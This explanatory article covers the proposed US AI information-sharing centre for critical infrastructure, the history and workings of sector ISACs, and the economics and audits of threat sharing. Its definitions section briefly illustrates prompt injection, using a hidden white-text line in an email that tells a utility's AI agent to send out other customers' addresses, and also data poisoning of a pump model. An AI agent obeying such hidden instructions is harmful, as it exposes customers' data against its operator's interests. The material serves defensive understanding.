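# The proposed AI information-sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) for critical infrastructure

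## What an information-sharing centre is, and the proposal for one on AI

An information-sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects reports of security threats, analyses them and passes the results to its members, who usually all work in one industry. American banks have had such a centre since 1999, and electricity companies, hospitals, water utilities and airlines now have their own. In July 2025 the US government proposed the AI-ISAC, which would cover security threats that involve artificial intelligence and serve all of these industries.

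The members of such centres run critical infrastructure, a term that Congress defined in 2001, shortly after the attacks of 11 September. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the definition covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal government sorts them into 16 sectors, from dams and chemicals to food and financial services. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that coordinates their protection, lists the sectors in *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*. The list includes information technology but has no sector for AI.

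Companies own much of this infrastructure. American banks, telephone networks, freight railways and refineries developed as businesses, and the federal government mostly left them in private hands, whereas many European governments nationalised their railways and power companies in the twentieth century. Water is an exception, since most Americans drink from systems that towns and counties own. The common claim that "most" US infrastructure is private is imprecise. The Congressional Research Service says only "much", and DHS's *Supporting Policy and Doctrine* attributes majority ownership to government and private bodies combined. Officials cannot see an attack inside a system that a company runs, so they depend on the owner to report it quickly, even when the report could damage the owner's reputation or bring in lawyers and regulators.

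Other owners depend on that report too, because attackers usually reuse their methods. They send one malicious file to thousands of firms, or exploit one weakness in a program that a whole industry runs, so what the first victim learns can help firms that have not yet been attacked. Gregory Baer, then an assistant Treasury secretary, compared the work to fighting influenza in testimony that appears in the USIS Washington File's *Excerpts* (2000). Just as doctors identify the strain, develop a vaccine and inoculate millions of people, security staff identify the malicious program, write a fix, tell users that they need it and deliver it. Baer thought that telling users and delivering the fix could be as daunting as the technical work. He also saw that companies would not warn others unprompted, because a firm under attack has little wish to publicise its trouble and spare its competitors the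 same.

### Directive 63 and the first centres

The idea of a standing body for this purpose dates from 22 May 1998, when President Clinton signed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (White House, 1998). The directive authorised the FBI to build up a national warning centre with investigators and links to the intelligence agencies. It also told officials to "strongly encourage" the creation of a single, company-owned "private sector information sharing and analysis center", and left its design to industry. The suggested model was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, so the centre would have deep technical expertise and no regulatory or police role. It would record what normal activity looks like on each kind of infrastructure, keep a library of past data and act as a clearinghouse "within and among the various sectors".

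After the directive, the government asked each sector to set up its own centre, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. Banking was among the first to do so. The Treasury convened the industry's security officers in October 1998, and at a second meeting, in March 1999, they gave priority to an information-sharing centre, largely because they worried that computers would fail at the turn of the year 2000. About a dozen large firms and industry utilities founded the Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC), which opened on 1 October 1999. Ferguson (1999), a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that day that preparing for the date change had already taught banks and regulators how to exchange information when something goes wrong. In early 2000 an existing telecommunications body took on the same role for its industry, according to NSTAC, the presidential advisory committee on telecommunications.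 The technology industry followed in January 2001, with executives of 19 companies involved, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Secretary Mineta Announces New Technology Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC)* (2001).

Baer called the banks' centre "an important experiment, but still just an experiment". He reported that it had shared critical information well during an earlier wave of attacks that flooded websites with traffic, but had done less well with the Love Bug. This worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, reached American firms by email on 4 May 2000. Firms with offices in Asia or Europe heard of it from colleagues as early as three or four in the morning, and many could warn their staff and shield their mail systems before opening for business.

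A centre exists to give that kind of notice, a few hours ahead, to firms without an office in Hong Kong. On the day, only a few members reported the worm, because the rest were too busy with their own machines or assumed that everybody knew. The centre's operator posted a notice early that morning, but the paging system meant to alert members failed to reach all of them. The Federal Reserve learned of the worm from Microsoft, and by about 8:30 the news agencies were carrying fairly accurate descriptions. A centre therefore adds something only when it is faster than software makers and the press, or has details that they lack.

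### Eight terms

Security staff use four words with fixed meanings, which the Love Bug worm illustrates. A *threat* is a person, group or program that could do harm, such as the worm or whoever released it. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use, such as office software that ran the worm's script when somebody opened the attachment. An *indicator* is an observable trace of an attack, such as the name "Very Funny.vbs", which one variant of the worm used and a mail filter could look for. An *incident* is an event that disrupts or endangers a system, as when some financial firms had to shut down their mail servers for hours or days.

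The other four terms concern AI.

- An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions with tools and does not only produce text. An electricity company might use one to read customers' emails, look up their accounts and book repair crews.
- *Prompt injection* means instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, which it then follows as if they came from its user. An email to the electricity company could include a line in white letters on a white background telling the agent to send out other customers' addresses.
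- *Data poisoning* is tampering with the data from which a model learns, or which it consults, so that it behaves wrongly. Somebody alters a water utility's pump records, and the utility's model comes to treat a dangerous pressure as normal.
- *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a model. They sit in files, and whoever copies the files has the model. A thief with the weights of a hospital's X-ray reader could run it at home and find out in private which doctored images fool it.

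A filter that blocks a file name does little against prompt injection, because an attacker can keep rewording the hidden instruction. A pump operator may not recognise a poisoned model as a security problem, since its output may just look like a bad forecast. These are both reasons for someone to collect such cases and explain them to people who run infrastructure, but they don't by themselves show that a new organisation should do it.

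### The wording of the 2025 proposal

In July 2025, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policies meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. Its passage on infrastructure raises two concerns. The first is that AI becomes a stronger tool for both attackers and defenders as it improves at programming, and many infrastructure owners have little money to spend on defence. The second is that the AI systems operators install can themselves be attacked, for instance through data poisoning.

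The proposal, which is one sentence long, calls for DHS to establish and lead an AI-ISAC. DHS would collaborate with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced AI models, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House. The centre is meant to encourage the country's critical infrastructure sectors to share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" with one another.

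This is a recommended action without statutory backing, and the sentence includes no deadline, budget or rule on membership. It also does not define an "AI-security" threat. Read narrowly, the phrase covers attacks on AI systems, such as a hidden instruction that makes a bank's AI agent act against the bank. A broad reading also includes attacks that criminals carry out with AI, such as a fraudulent email written by a chatbot. The existing centres have circulated warnings about fraudulent email for years, so a broad AI-ISAC would repeat much of their work. Reporters have tended to assume the broad reading. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, expected the centre to help with sophisticated phishing (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and autonomous malware as well as vulnerabilities in AI models.

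### A centre for a technology

Cybersecurity Dive also noted that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a specific technology rather than a sector. That is true within the American system of sector centres, but outside it, OT-ISAC already deals with operational technology, the control equipment in plants and pipelines.

Members of a sector centre have similar systems and concerns. Two banks, for example, answer to the same regulators, and each knows without explanation what a warning about payment software means for it. Users of an AI model may have nothing else in common. The same model can answer customers' questions at a bank, summarise notes in a hospital and plan maintenance for a power company, so one weakness can expose all three at once. The model's developer, which is the company able to fix the weakness, belongs to none of these sectors. A centre built around the technology could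 bring the developer and the users together, but it would have less local knowledge. A specialist in prompt injection does not know, for instance, which pumps a town can do without.

Sector centres already pass warnings to one another through their National Council, so they are less separate than they appear on an organisation chart. The technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, argued for building on the existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Clinton's directive had originally described a single clearinghouse across sectors, and the division by industry came later.

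Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, described a report that urged the government to add AI to the official list of critical infrastructure sectors, with CISA as lead agency for protecting models and data centres. If the government did so, an AI centre would look much like the others, with members from a single industry. The Action Plan instead describes a centre for sharing information across the sectors that use AI.

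### Warnings, responses and vulnerability data

An AI centre might do any of three jobs, which have conflicting requirements. Warnings have to go out quickly and reach a wide audience. A notice that emails with a certain hidden text are hijacking scheduling agents is useful within the hour, even if nobody yet knows who is sending them. Coordinating a response involves far fewer people, all with authority over the affected systems. The utility, the model's developer and perhaps the cloud company that hosts the model have to agree on who switches off what, and in which order.

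Vulnerability data requires secrecy above all. A precise description of an unfixed weakness is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, so it has to stay within a small group until a fix is ready. In 1998, President Clinton commissioned a study of how to share such material without exposing it to "those who will misuse it". Having thousands of members helps a centre spread warnings but makes it a poor place to keep details of unfixed flaws.

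In its 2025 plan, the White House gave the AI-ISAC only the task of sharing threat information and listed related work separately. DHS is to issue guidance to companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency that includes CAISI, is to make sure incident-response teams have standards and equipment that take AI into account. The plan also calls for changes to CISA's playbooks, its written procedures for incidents, so that security chiefs in federal agencies consult their AI and privacy officials and CAISI. Federal agencies are to share vulnerabilities they know of with companies "as appropriate", through existing channels.

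Later accounts make these distinctions less clear. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* described the AI-ISAC as one formal channel for threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports. Part of the vulnerability work has since gone to Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws. In July 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported its launch.

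The AI-ISAC is still a plan, with no public sign of a launch by early December 2026. On 3 February, Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, told reporters that it was "a pre-decisional memo" with several options and that he knew of no launch date, Nextgov reported. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that a new White House group working with infrastructure operators on AI security did not include CISA, the cybersecurity agency of the department that was supposed to lead the centre.

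## How a sector centre works, from one member's report to an alert for all

The older centres have had about 25 years to work out how to pass a warning from one company to the rest, and an AI centre would probably borrow much of their routine. In a hypothetical case, a clerk at a regional bank opens an emailed invoice, and a program hidden in the file starts to collect passwords. Security staff notice the strange traffic, disconnect the clerk's computer and keep a copy of the file. The bank belongs to FS-ISAC, the centre for financial firms, and FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* describe what happens next.

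### The bank's report

The staff log in to SHARE, an application that holds all of FS-ISAC's alerts, and enter the email's apparent sender, a fingerprint of the file, and the network address to which the program was sending the passwords. They could also email the centre's analysts. FS-ISAC also takes reports of card fraud, physical incidents and unpublished vulnerabilities, but a news story about a virus counts as a submission only if the member can connect it with something that happened at its own firm.

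Electricity companies report to their own centre, the E-ISAC, in much the same way. E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) recommends email or a web portal for routine matters and a telephone call for an attack in progress. Members should report early with whatever they have and fill in the details later.

Many reports still come late or never, because staff are busy with repairs, as they were during the Love Bug outbreak, and a manager may want a lawyer to read the report first. A hasty report can also leave out what others need most. For instance, it may give the file's name, which the attacker changes with every email, but not its fingerprint. A report to the E-ISAC also doesn't replace the reports that regulators require, so a utility may have to describe the same incident twice.

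### Removing the bank's name

FS-ISAC does not name the source of an alert unless the source explicitly agrees. The E-ISAC follows the same practice, though its members may post under their own names. Even with the bank's name removed from the top of a report, the evidence can identify the bank, for example if the attacker set up a fake login page with the bank's name in the web address. An analyst who overlooks this exposes the bank, but deleting the address would leave the other members with nothing to block.

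Anonymity also makes a report harder to judge and may encourage sharing less than expected. Denise Anderson, who heads the health industry's centre, told the RSAC security conference in March 2026 that in the early days of FS-ISAC, banks were reluctant to put their names to reports, which discouraged others from sharing. She said members contributed more once they saw who was contributing (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

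### Checking and matching

FS-ISAC's software confirms that the report comes from a real member, extracts the indicators and looks them up in the centre's own records and in commercial databases. This lookup, called enrichment, might show that the network address first appeared three days ago and that a credit union in another state has already reported it. The bank and the credit union each have one odd email, and only somebody who holds both reports can tell that a campaign is under way. An analyst then reads the submission and prepares the alert.

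A wrong indicator can do damage. The suspicious address may belong to a cloud company that hosts thousands of legitimate websites, and members who block it will lose access to all of them. Indicators also go out of date, because attackers abandon an address after a few days and somebody harmless takes it over. Since feeds copy from one another, three apparent confirmations may come from a single mistaken report.

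The MS-ISAC, which serves state and local governments, found a good deal of this material when its analysts reviewed their sources in 2024. They removed or restricted several sources, some of them federal, according to *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*, a paper from the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs the MS-ISAC. These federal sources had supplied over 35% of all incoming data, but on average less than 2% of it was both unique and shareable. The Center published these figures after losing its federal grant, so it had good reason to argue that the loss did little harm. Still, the figures suggest that the number of indicators a centre sends out is a poor measure of its value.

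### Labelling the alert

Before the alert goes out, it needs a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, which determines how far a recipient may pass it on. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the protocol. It released the current version, 2.0, in August 2022, according to the encyclopaedia entry *System for classifying sensitive information*. The table follows the wording in *Traffic Light Protocol* and takes its examples from the invented case.

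| Label | Who may have the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the named recipients, or the people at a meeting | The bank tells two analysts on a call that the intruder is still inside and does not know that anyone is watching |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know | Details of how the program got past a mail filter that many banks use |
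| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know | The attacker's network addresses, which a security company may pass to the small banks it protects |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels | A description of the false invoice for security staff in any industry |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public notice on how to recognise the email |

A label that is too strict keeps the warning from firms that need it. If the label is too loose, the warning may reach the attacker, who then changes address. The protocol also relies on recipients to follow it, because no technical barrier stops them from forwarding an AMBER message. FS-ISAC requires compliance in its membership contract, which binds firms even after they leave, and treats anything without a label as AMBER.

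Centres don't all use the labels the same way. FS-ISAC's rules use the older set, which has WHITE instead of CLEAR and no AMBER+STRICT. They also let a member pass AMBER information to contractors that help to protect it, whereas FIRST's text refers to clients. These differences are small, but a centre that took reports from banks, hospitals and power companies would have to settle them.

The label can mean a delay for people outside a centre. The Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC® Membership FAQ* says the public will get a cleaned-up version of its analysts' reports about two weeks after members do. Shorter advisories usually appear on the Center's website within 72 hours. Its public feed contains only indicators that came from open sources or no longer turn up in members' cases.

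### Sending it out

FS-ISAC posts a written alert in SHARE for groups of members, which it sorts by region, interest and level of membership. Security software needs the same facts in a fixed form, and for this most centres use STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). A simplified STIX record for the bank's file might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "created": "2026-12-01T14:20:00Z",
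  "name": "Password thief in false invoice",
  "pattern": "[file:hashes.'SHA-256' = '9c41...07e2']",
  "indicator_types": ["malicious-activity"],
  "valid_from": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z"
}
```

The pattern is the most important line. SHA-256 is a formula that turns the contents of any file into a string of 64 characters (shortened in the example). Two copies of the same file produce the same string, whatever their names, so a program can look for the false invoice on thousands of computers without anyone opening it. A full record also has an identification number and can include restrictions on sharing.

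In an introductory walkthrough from OASIS, the standards body that publishes STIX, a company creates a second record describing the malicious program and a third linking it to the indicator. The company then puts all three in a bundle on a server that uses TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), the protocol for moving such records between machines. Each member's software logs in and downloads whatever has arrived since its last visit. If the software finds the file on the member's network, the member can send back a short record called a sighting. The centre can use sightings to see how far a campaign has spread, without anyone writing a report.

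Both FS-ISAC and the E-ISAC offer such a feed. FS-ISAC closes accounts idle for more than 90 days, which suggests some members ask for the feed and then never connect it.

The centres rely on people for urgent warnings. The E-ISAC can issue an "all-points bulletin" and hold a conference call for the whole industry, often within hours of a major event, according to its chief executive in *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025). Warnings that start with the government can take far longer. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), an audit for Congress, describes a case in which the FBI told an organisation about a threat about five months after it was discovered. The auditors counted 11 methods that 14 federal agencies used to share such information, and they asked CISA to assess whether any should be dropped. In September 2025 CISA sent them evidence of extra briefings, but it had still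 not compared the methods.

### Loading it into the defences

A member that receives the record can search old mail and computers for the file, in case the invoice has already arrived, and set its mail filter to block further copies. A cautious bank records a new indicator's matches for a while without blocking anything, because an error could stop its own payments.

This last step depends on the member's staff, and small institutions may have nobody to do it. For American banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion, FS-ISAC has a class of participant that gets only critical notices and does not use the sharing platforms. The fingerprint also stops matching if the attacker changes even one character in the file, because the formula then gives a different string, and the filter lets the new copy through. FS-ISAC therefore encourages members to share detection rules, which look for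 telltale fragments inside a file or in network traffic and may still work after such a change.

### Membership, watch desks and chat

A criminal with a login to SHARE could see which of his tools the banks had noticed, so FS-ISAC vets firms before admitting them. Membership is open only to regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Each user needs a profile and a second proof of identity to log in, and a firm must report at once when a user leaves. Security suppliers can join as affiliates but cannot open SHARE or the members' chat. Members pay according to their tier, which determines how many people get access to SHARE and whether the automated feed costs extra.

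FS-ISAC does not let regulators into these channels, except for staff who protect a regulator's own computers. A bank would hesitate to describe a mistake if its supervisor could read the report. FS-ISAC runs a separate forum, CERES, for central banks and supervisors. In Europe, some central banks share threat data directly with the firms they oversee, and the ECB's *CIISI-EU Community Rulebook* requires them to maintain an information barrier between their security teams and their supervisors.

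Attacks can come at any hour, so the E-ISAC staffs a watch desk day and night, and the MS-ISAC also has a round-the-clock operations centre. This is expensive, because filling one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five full-time people, allowing for holidays and illness. The Space ISAC, which protects satellite systems and has over 120 members, opened a watch centre in Colorado Springs in 2023. Its chairman, Visner (2026), told Congress that the organisation hopes to reach 24-hour coverage through new hubs in Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, each of which would take over the watch during its own daytime.

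Much of the contact between members is less formal. FS-ISAC's chat service, CONNECT, is open to all employees of member firms, who use it to talk about public reports, fraud or which security technique to try. Because the members compete with one another, they may not discuss prices or business plans, and nobody may use the centre to organise a boycott of a supplier. Committees of members set a threat level for their own region, and FS-ISAC holds regional calls twice a month. The Space ISAC has working groups on longer-term problems such as quantum security.

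Members sometimes help each other directly. Anderson told the RSAC audience that when hackers linked to Iran flooded American banks with traffic in 2012, they mistakenly hit a small Midwestern bank that shared its name with a large institution. Other FS-ISAC members sent people to get it running again.

### Three centres and their money

FS-ISAC, the E-ISAC and the MS-ISAC do similar work but differ in who pays for it. The table's source for E-ISAC membership is Ball, and its source for MS-ISAC membership is Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026).

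| | FS-ISAC | E-ISAC | MS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 5,000 financial firms | More than 1,900 member and partner organisations | 5,618 public bodies in June 2026, after 18,574 in September 2025 |
| Main source of money | Dues | Charges on the electricity industry | Federal funds until September 2025, now fees |
| Regulators | Outside the members' channels | Part of the body that enforces grid standards, but separate from enforcement | Not run by a regulator |

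The E-ISAC is unusual because it is a division of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces security standards for the grid. According to Ball, who runs the centre, a strict code of conduct and a separate organisation keep it apart from NERC's enforcement staff. His assurance is weak evidence by itself, but utilities with more than 85% of North America's electricity meters belong to the centre.

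Being part of NERC gives the centre a steady income and some unusual resources. With the Department of Energy, it manages a programme that puts monitoring devices on the networks of utilities that pay to take part. In October 2022 the programme began reporting to those utilities on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, about seven months before Microsoft and CISA told the public.

Electricity customers ultimately pay the cost, and public utilities have begun to object. In July, the American Public Power Association (2026) and two allied groups wrote that NERC's charges for all its work will reach $153 million a year by 2029, up from $78 million in 2022. They asked NERC to look for duplication with federal agencies in threat intelligence and AI security, and a federal AI-ISAC would be another example of it.

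A centre that depends on one large funder may have to charge its members if that funder withdraws, as the MS-ISAC did. For more than 20 years, federal money let states, towns, schools and public hospitals join for free. On 6 March 2025 the government cancelled ten categories of the centre's work, including threat analysis and help with incidents. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) put the cut at $10 million. The Center for Internet Security covered the gap from its own funds, at roughly $1 million a month, until the rest of the federal agreement ended on 30 September. It introduced paid membership in June and moved entirely to that model on 1 October. CISA said it would instead support local governments with grants and free tools.

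Within nine months the centre had lost about 70% of its members. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost what a state official called "a shared operating picture". Kentucky decided that membership was not worth the price. To help the smallest places, the Center gave free or cheaper membership to 254 of the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million. Senator Mark Warner drafted a bill to restore the federal money.

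John Gilligan, the Center's chief executive, says that the quality of its intelligence has not suffered. That is plausible for the data it collects, which still comes from nearly 1,100 network sensors and about 400,000 computers and other devices, only slightly fewer than before. But a town that has left the centre gets its warnings through the public reports, up to two weeks late.

While the MS-ISAC was shrinking, eight leading telecommunications companies set up a centre that needs no federal money. AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo announced the Communications Cybersecurity ISAC (C2 ISAC) on 19 May 2026. The industry's existing centre, which dates from 1984, includes government agencies as well as companies. The new one is for companies only, as IEEE ComSoc's *Analysis & Implications of the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center*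 points out. AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) says the centre aims to make sharing faster and more useful as AI changes the threats. The founders' security chiefs form the board, and Valerie Moon, who has held senior posts at CISA and the FBI, is executive director. The centre planned to start work in June.

Eight companies can agree more quickly than several thousand, and these eight had reason to hurry because another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into nine American telecommunications companies by late 2024. The arrangement does less for small carriers, which did not help found it.

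### AI in the centres' own work

Ordinary software already does much of the sorting in a centre. FS-ISAC's programs extract and look up indicators, and the MS-ISAC automated more of its matching and distribution as it lost staff. A language model could also read reports written in plain English, notice when two banks describe the same trick in different words, and draft the alert.

In March 2026 the centres were only starting to try AI. Anderson said at RSAC that the Health-ISAC was looking into using it to send alerts faster and to gather public information for its daily reports. She thought it took "a lot of the noise out of the work". Pam Lindemoen, the security chief of the centre for shops and hotels, feared that faster alerts would bring more noise, and that members would stop trusting a centre whose warnings got worse. She said of the AI products on offer, "I'm just not seeing anything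 on the market right now that people trust."

Models have improved a great deal since March, but that does little to address one of Lindemoen's worries, that AI analysis would break the "chain of custody", the record of where each piece of information came from and who has handled it. In the invented case, a model might merge the bank's report with a blog post and a tip from the FBI into one paragraph. A reader could no longer tell which facts came from a victim, and an AMBER detail might end up in a GREEN alert. A centre can reduce this danger by having ordinary software copy the indicators and labels, the model write only the explanation, and an analyst approve the result.

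Faster drafting would also not speed up the slowest parts of the process. A bank's lawyer would still have to approve the report, and a small credit union may still have no one to act on the alert. John Denning, FS-ISAC's security chief, told the same audience that trust becomes valuable when members turn it into action, and that his centre was concentrating on advice they could carry out. The National Council of ISACs, which Anderson chairs, was considering a working group where all sectors could compare their experience with AI.

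## Why members hold back, and what studies find that sharing achieves

The bank that reported the false invoice gained nothing from the alert that followed, because its own staff had already found the malicious program. It paid for a lawyer's time and risked customers, regulators or the press hearing of the incident, while the other members got a free warning.

Suppose a centre has 200 members, and a breach would cost any of them $10 million. One member's report lowers every other member's risk of a breach that year by 0.05 percentage points. The report is then worth $5,000 to each of them (0.0005 × $10 million) and $995,000 to all 199. If reporting costs the sender $50,000, the group gains $945,000 overall, but a sender that counts only its own money has no financial reason to report. The others could cover its cost by paying about $250 each, though a standing reward would also attract worthless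 reports.

In the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the Justice Department describes companies that expect cooperation with law enforcement to hurt their business or cause trouble with regulators. Others fear that sharing information with competitors could break antitrust law, even though the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) was written to protect companies that share threat data.

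Federal agencies also hold back, even though they have no customers to lose. CISA officials told auditors that some agencies don't want to spend staff time preparing their data for outsiders, and others doubt that they have anything new to offer (DHS Office of Inspector General, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, 2025). The work of preparing data is therefore one deterrent to sharing, and legal protection does not remove it.

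### Two models of sharing and spending

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that belong to a sharing body. Each firm chooses its security spending so as to keep its total expected cost as low as possible:

total cost = P(x, θy) × L + x

Here x is the firm's own spending, y is the other firm's spending, L is the loss from a breach, and θ is the fraction of the other firm's security knowledge that it passes on. The probability of a breach, P, falls as either x or θy rises, but by less with each extra dollar. The assumptions are that L is fixed, that a firm neither gains nor loses when its partner suffers a breach, and that outside knowledge never makes a firm's own spending more productive.

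In the simplest model, knowledge from a partner firm replaces a firm's own spending dollar for dollar. If two identical firms would each spend $1 million alone, and each shares half of what it knows, each spends about $667,000 and receives knowledge worth about $333,000. Each firm then gets the same protection as it would alone for two-thirds of the money.

In the general version, sharing never raises a firm's spending, but its security can improve or get worse. Under one formula, with a loss of 100 units and outside knowledge worth 3, the firm cuts its own spending from 9 units to 4, and its risk of a breach falls from 10% to 5%. Under another formula with the same loss, spending falls from 1.70 to 1.56 units, but the risk rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the extra risk costs, so a centre can help its members' budgets without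 making them safer.

These results hold if somebody enforces the sharing. In Gordon and colleagues' model, when each of the two firms chooses how much to share, neither shares anything, even though sharing has no direct cost. This is because a firm that receives more help spends less itself, and so has less knowledge to send back. Members would therefore have a motive to take information without sharing their own, even if there were no legal costs and no leaks.

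One proposed remedy is to charge each member for the breach losses of the others, minus the losses they would expect if everyone cooperated fully. A firm that withheld a warning would then pay for the consequences, and among firms that cooperated the payments would average out to zero. But the centre would have to verify every loss and know every member's risk, and a bank would have to agree to pay when a competitor is hacked.

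Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a different conclusion about spending. They model two firms that sell competing products. The firms first decide how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Better security attracts customers, and some of the added confidence spreads to the rival's product. In this model, sharing and investment reinforce each other, so when one firm does more of either, the other does more too. The benefits are greater when the firms are larger and when customers can switch between them more easily.

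The models' results differ because they rest on different assumptions about what security is for. Gordon and colleagues (2003) assume that it only prevents losses, so a firm that gets outside help has a reason to spend less. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) assume that it also helps sell products. They had in mind centres such as the IT-ISAC, some of whose members sell security software to large corporations. A water utility is closer to the 2003 model, since its customers can't switch suppliers. An AI developer that sells to banks and hospitals may be closer to the 2005 model, provided that its customers can tell which AI model is safer.

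Both results follow from assumptions about how firms behave, not from records of what members of real centres did. Gal-Or and Ghose do agree with the other study that firms left to themselves share less than is best for society, and that a publicly funded centre would have to offer them extra incentives.

### Reciprocity, anonymity and small groups

Suppose all 200 members of the hypothetical centre agree to report one attack a year. Reporting costs each member $50,000, and each receives 199 warnings, worth up to $995,000 if no two cover the same threat. Everyone gains, but a member that breaks the agreement saves $50,000, still receives every warning, and probably goes unnoticed among 200 firms.

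In a group of 20, the other members would notice if one withheld its report. Each member receives 19 warnings a year, worth $95,000 in total, and pays $50,000 for its own report, a net gain of $45,000. A member that withholds its report saves $50,000 once, but if the others expel it, it loses $45,000 in every later year. By the end of the third year, it would have lost more than it saved.

The group can also be too small. With ten members, each receives warnings worth only $45,000, which is less than the cost of a report. But reporting is usually cheaper in small groups, because people who know each other can phone without a long legal review and can more easily trace a leak. If the cost falls to $10,000, each of the ten members has a net gain of $35,000, although the other 190 firms receive no warnings.

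Reciprocity can also reduce embarrassment. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that a leaked report does a firm less harm if its rival has disclosed breaches too. A bank that admits a break-in looks less careless if 19 others have done the same.

Anonymity reduces the cost of reporting but adds no reward. If it cuts the sender's cost from $50,000 to $15,000, the sender still saves money by not reporting. It also hides who contributes, so members cannot thank those who share or put pressure on those who don't. Consistent with this, Denise Anderson recalls that banks shared more once they could see who else was sharing. A centre's own staff usually know the source of a report, so they could reserve the best material for contributing members without naming them. That rule would be hard on a small credit union, which may have no staff to detect an attack and needs the warnings most.

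### The audits of Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government has run a large, free pool of this kind since 2016. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a CISA service, passes machine-readable threat records between companies, government bodies, sector centres and foreign partners. It removes the source's name before distributing them, and participants can receive records without contributing any. The 2015 Act requires inspectors general to review federal sharing every two years, which has produced an unusually long series of figures. The table shows figures from the DHS Office of Inspector General. Its last column includes both indicators and defensive measures, such as ways to block an attack.

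| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Participation in CISA's threat-sharing service fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The number of items shared did not track participation, because it depended on one or two large contributors. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that it dropped by 93% from 2020 to 2022, mainly because a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part. The recovery in 2024 came from one security company, which joined that March and supplied 89%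 of the items in the collection open to all participants.

CISA's 2024 total of 10.3 million items is also probably inflated by double counting. CISA added up separate collections, chiefly one for all participants and one for federal agencies, and the new company supplied more than 4 million items to each. Without that company, the collection open to all participants would have held roughly 550,000 items in 2024, not much more than the 514,000 of the year before.

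Earlier audits had found that most participants took data without giving any. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) blamed the service's limited quality partly on a lack of staff and partly on the fact that so few participants shared indicators with CISA. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) later found that participation had grown but quality had improved little. This is close to what Gordon and colleagues predict for a voluntary pool, although the audits can't distinguish the effects of free-riding from those of poor software or weak recruitment.

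Users complained more about the work of sorting records than about the number of them. AIS had no collections for particular sectors, so a utility had to search all the records for the few relevant to it. The Commerce Department said many records lacked the context needed to judge whether they were still relevant. The Treasury's security team received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General. CISA has tried to help by scoring each record so that recipients can filter out the doubtful ones.

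Some evidence favours the service. The ten private participants that answered the DHS auditors' questions called it useful and effective, but the auditors had approached 135, and no federal agency replied. The inspectors general of seven departments and agencies also jointly concluded that federal information sharing as a whole had improved in 2023 and 2024.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or $114,000 a year for each of its 105 direct participants in 2024. The cost per user is lower, since sector centres and agencies can pass the data on to others. CISA reported spending $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 but could not give auditors a detailed breakdown, according to The Record.

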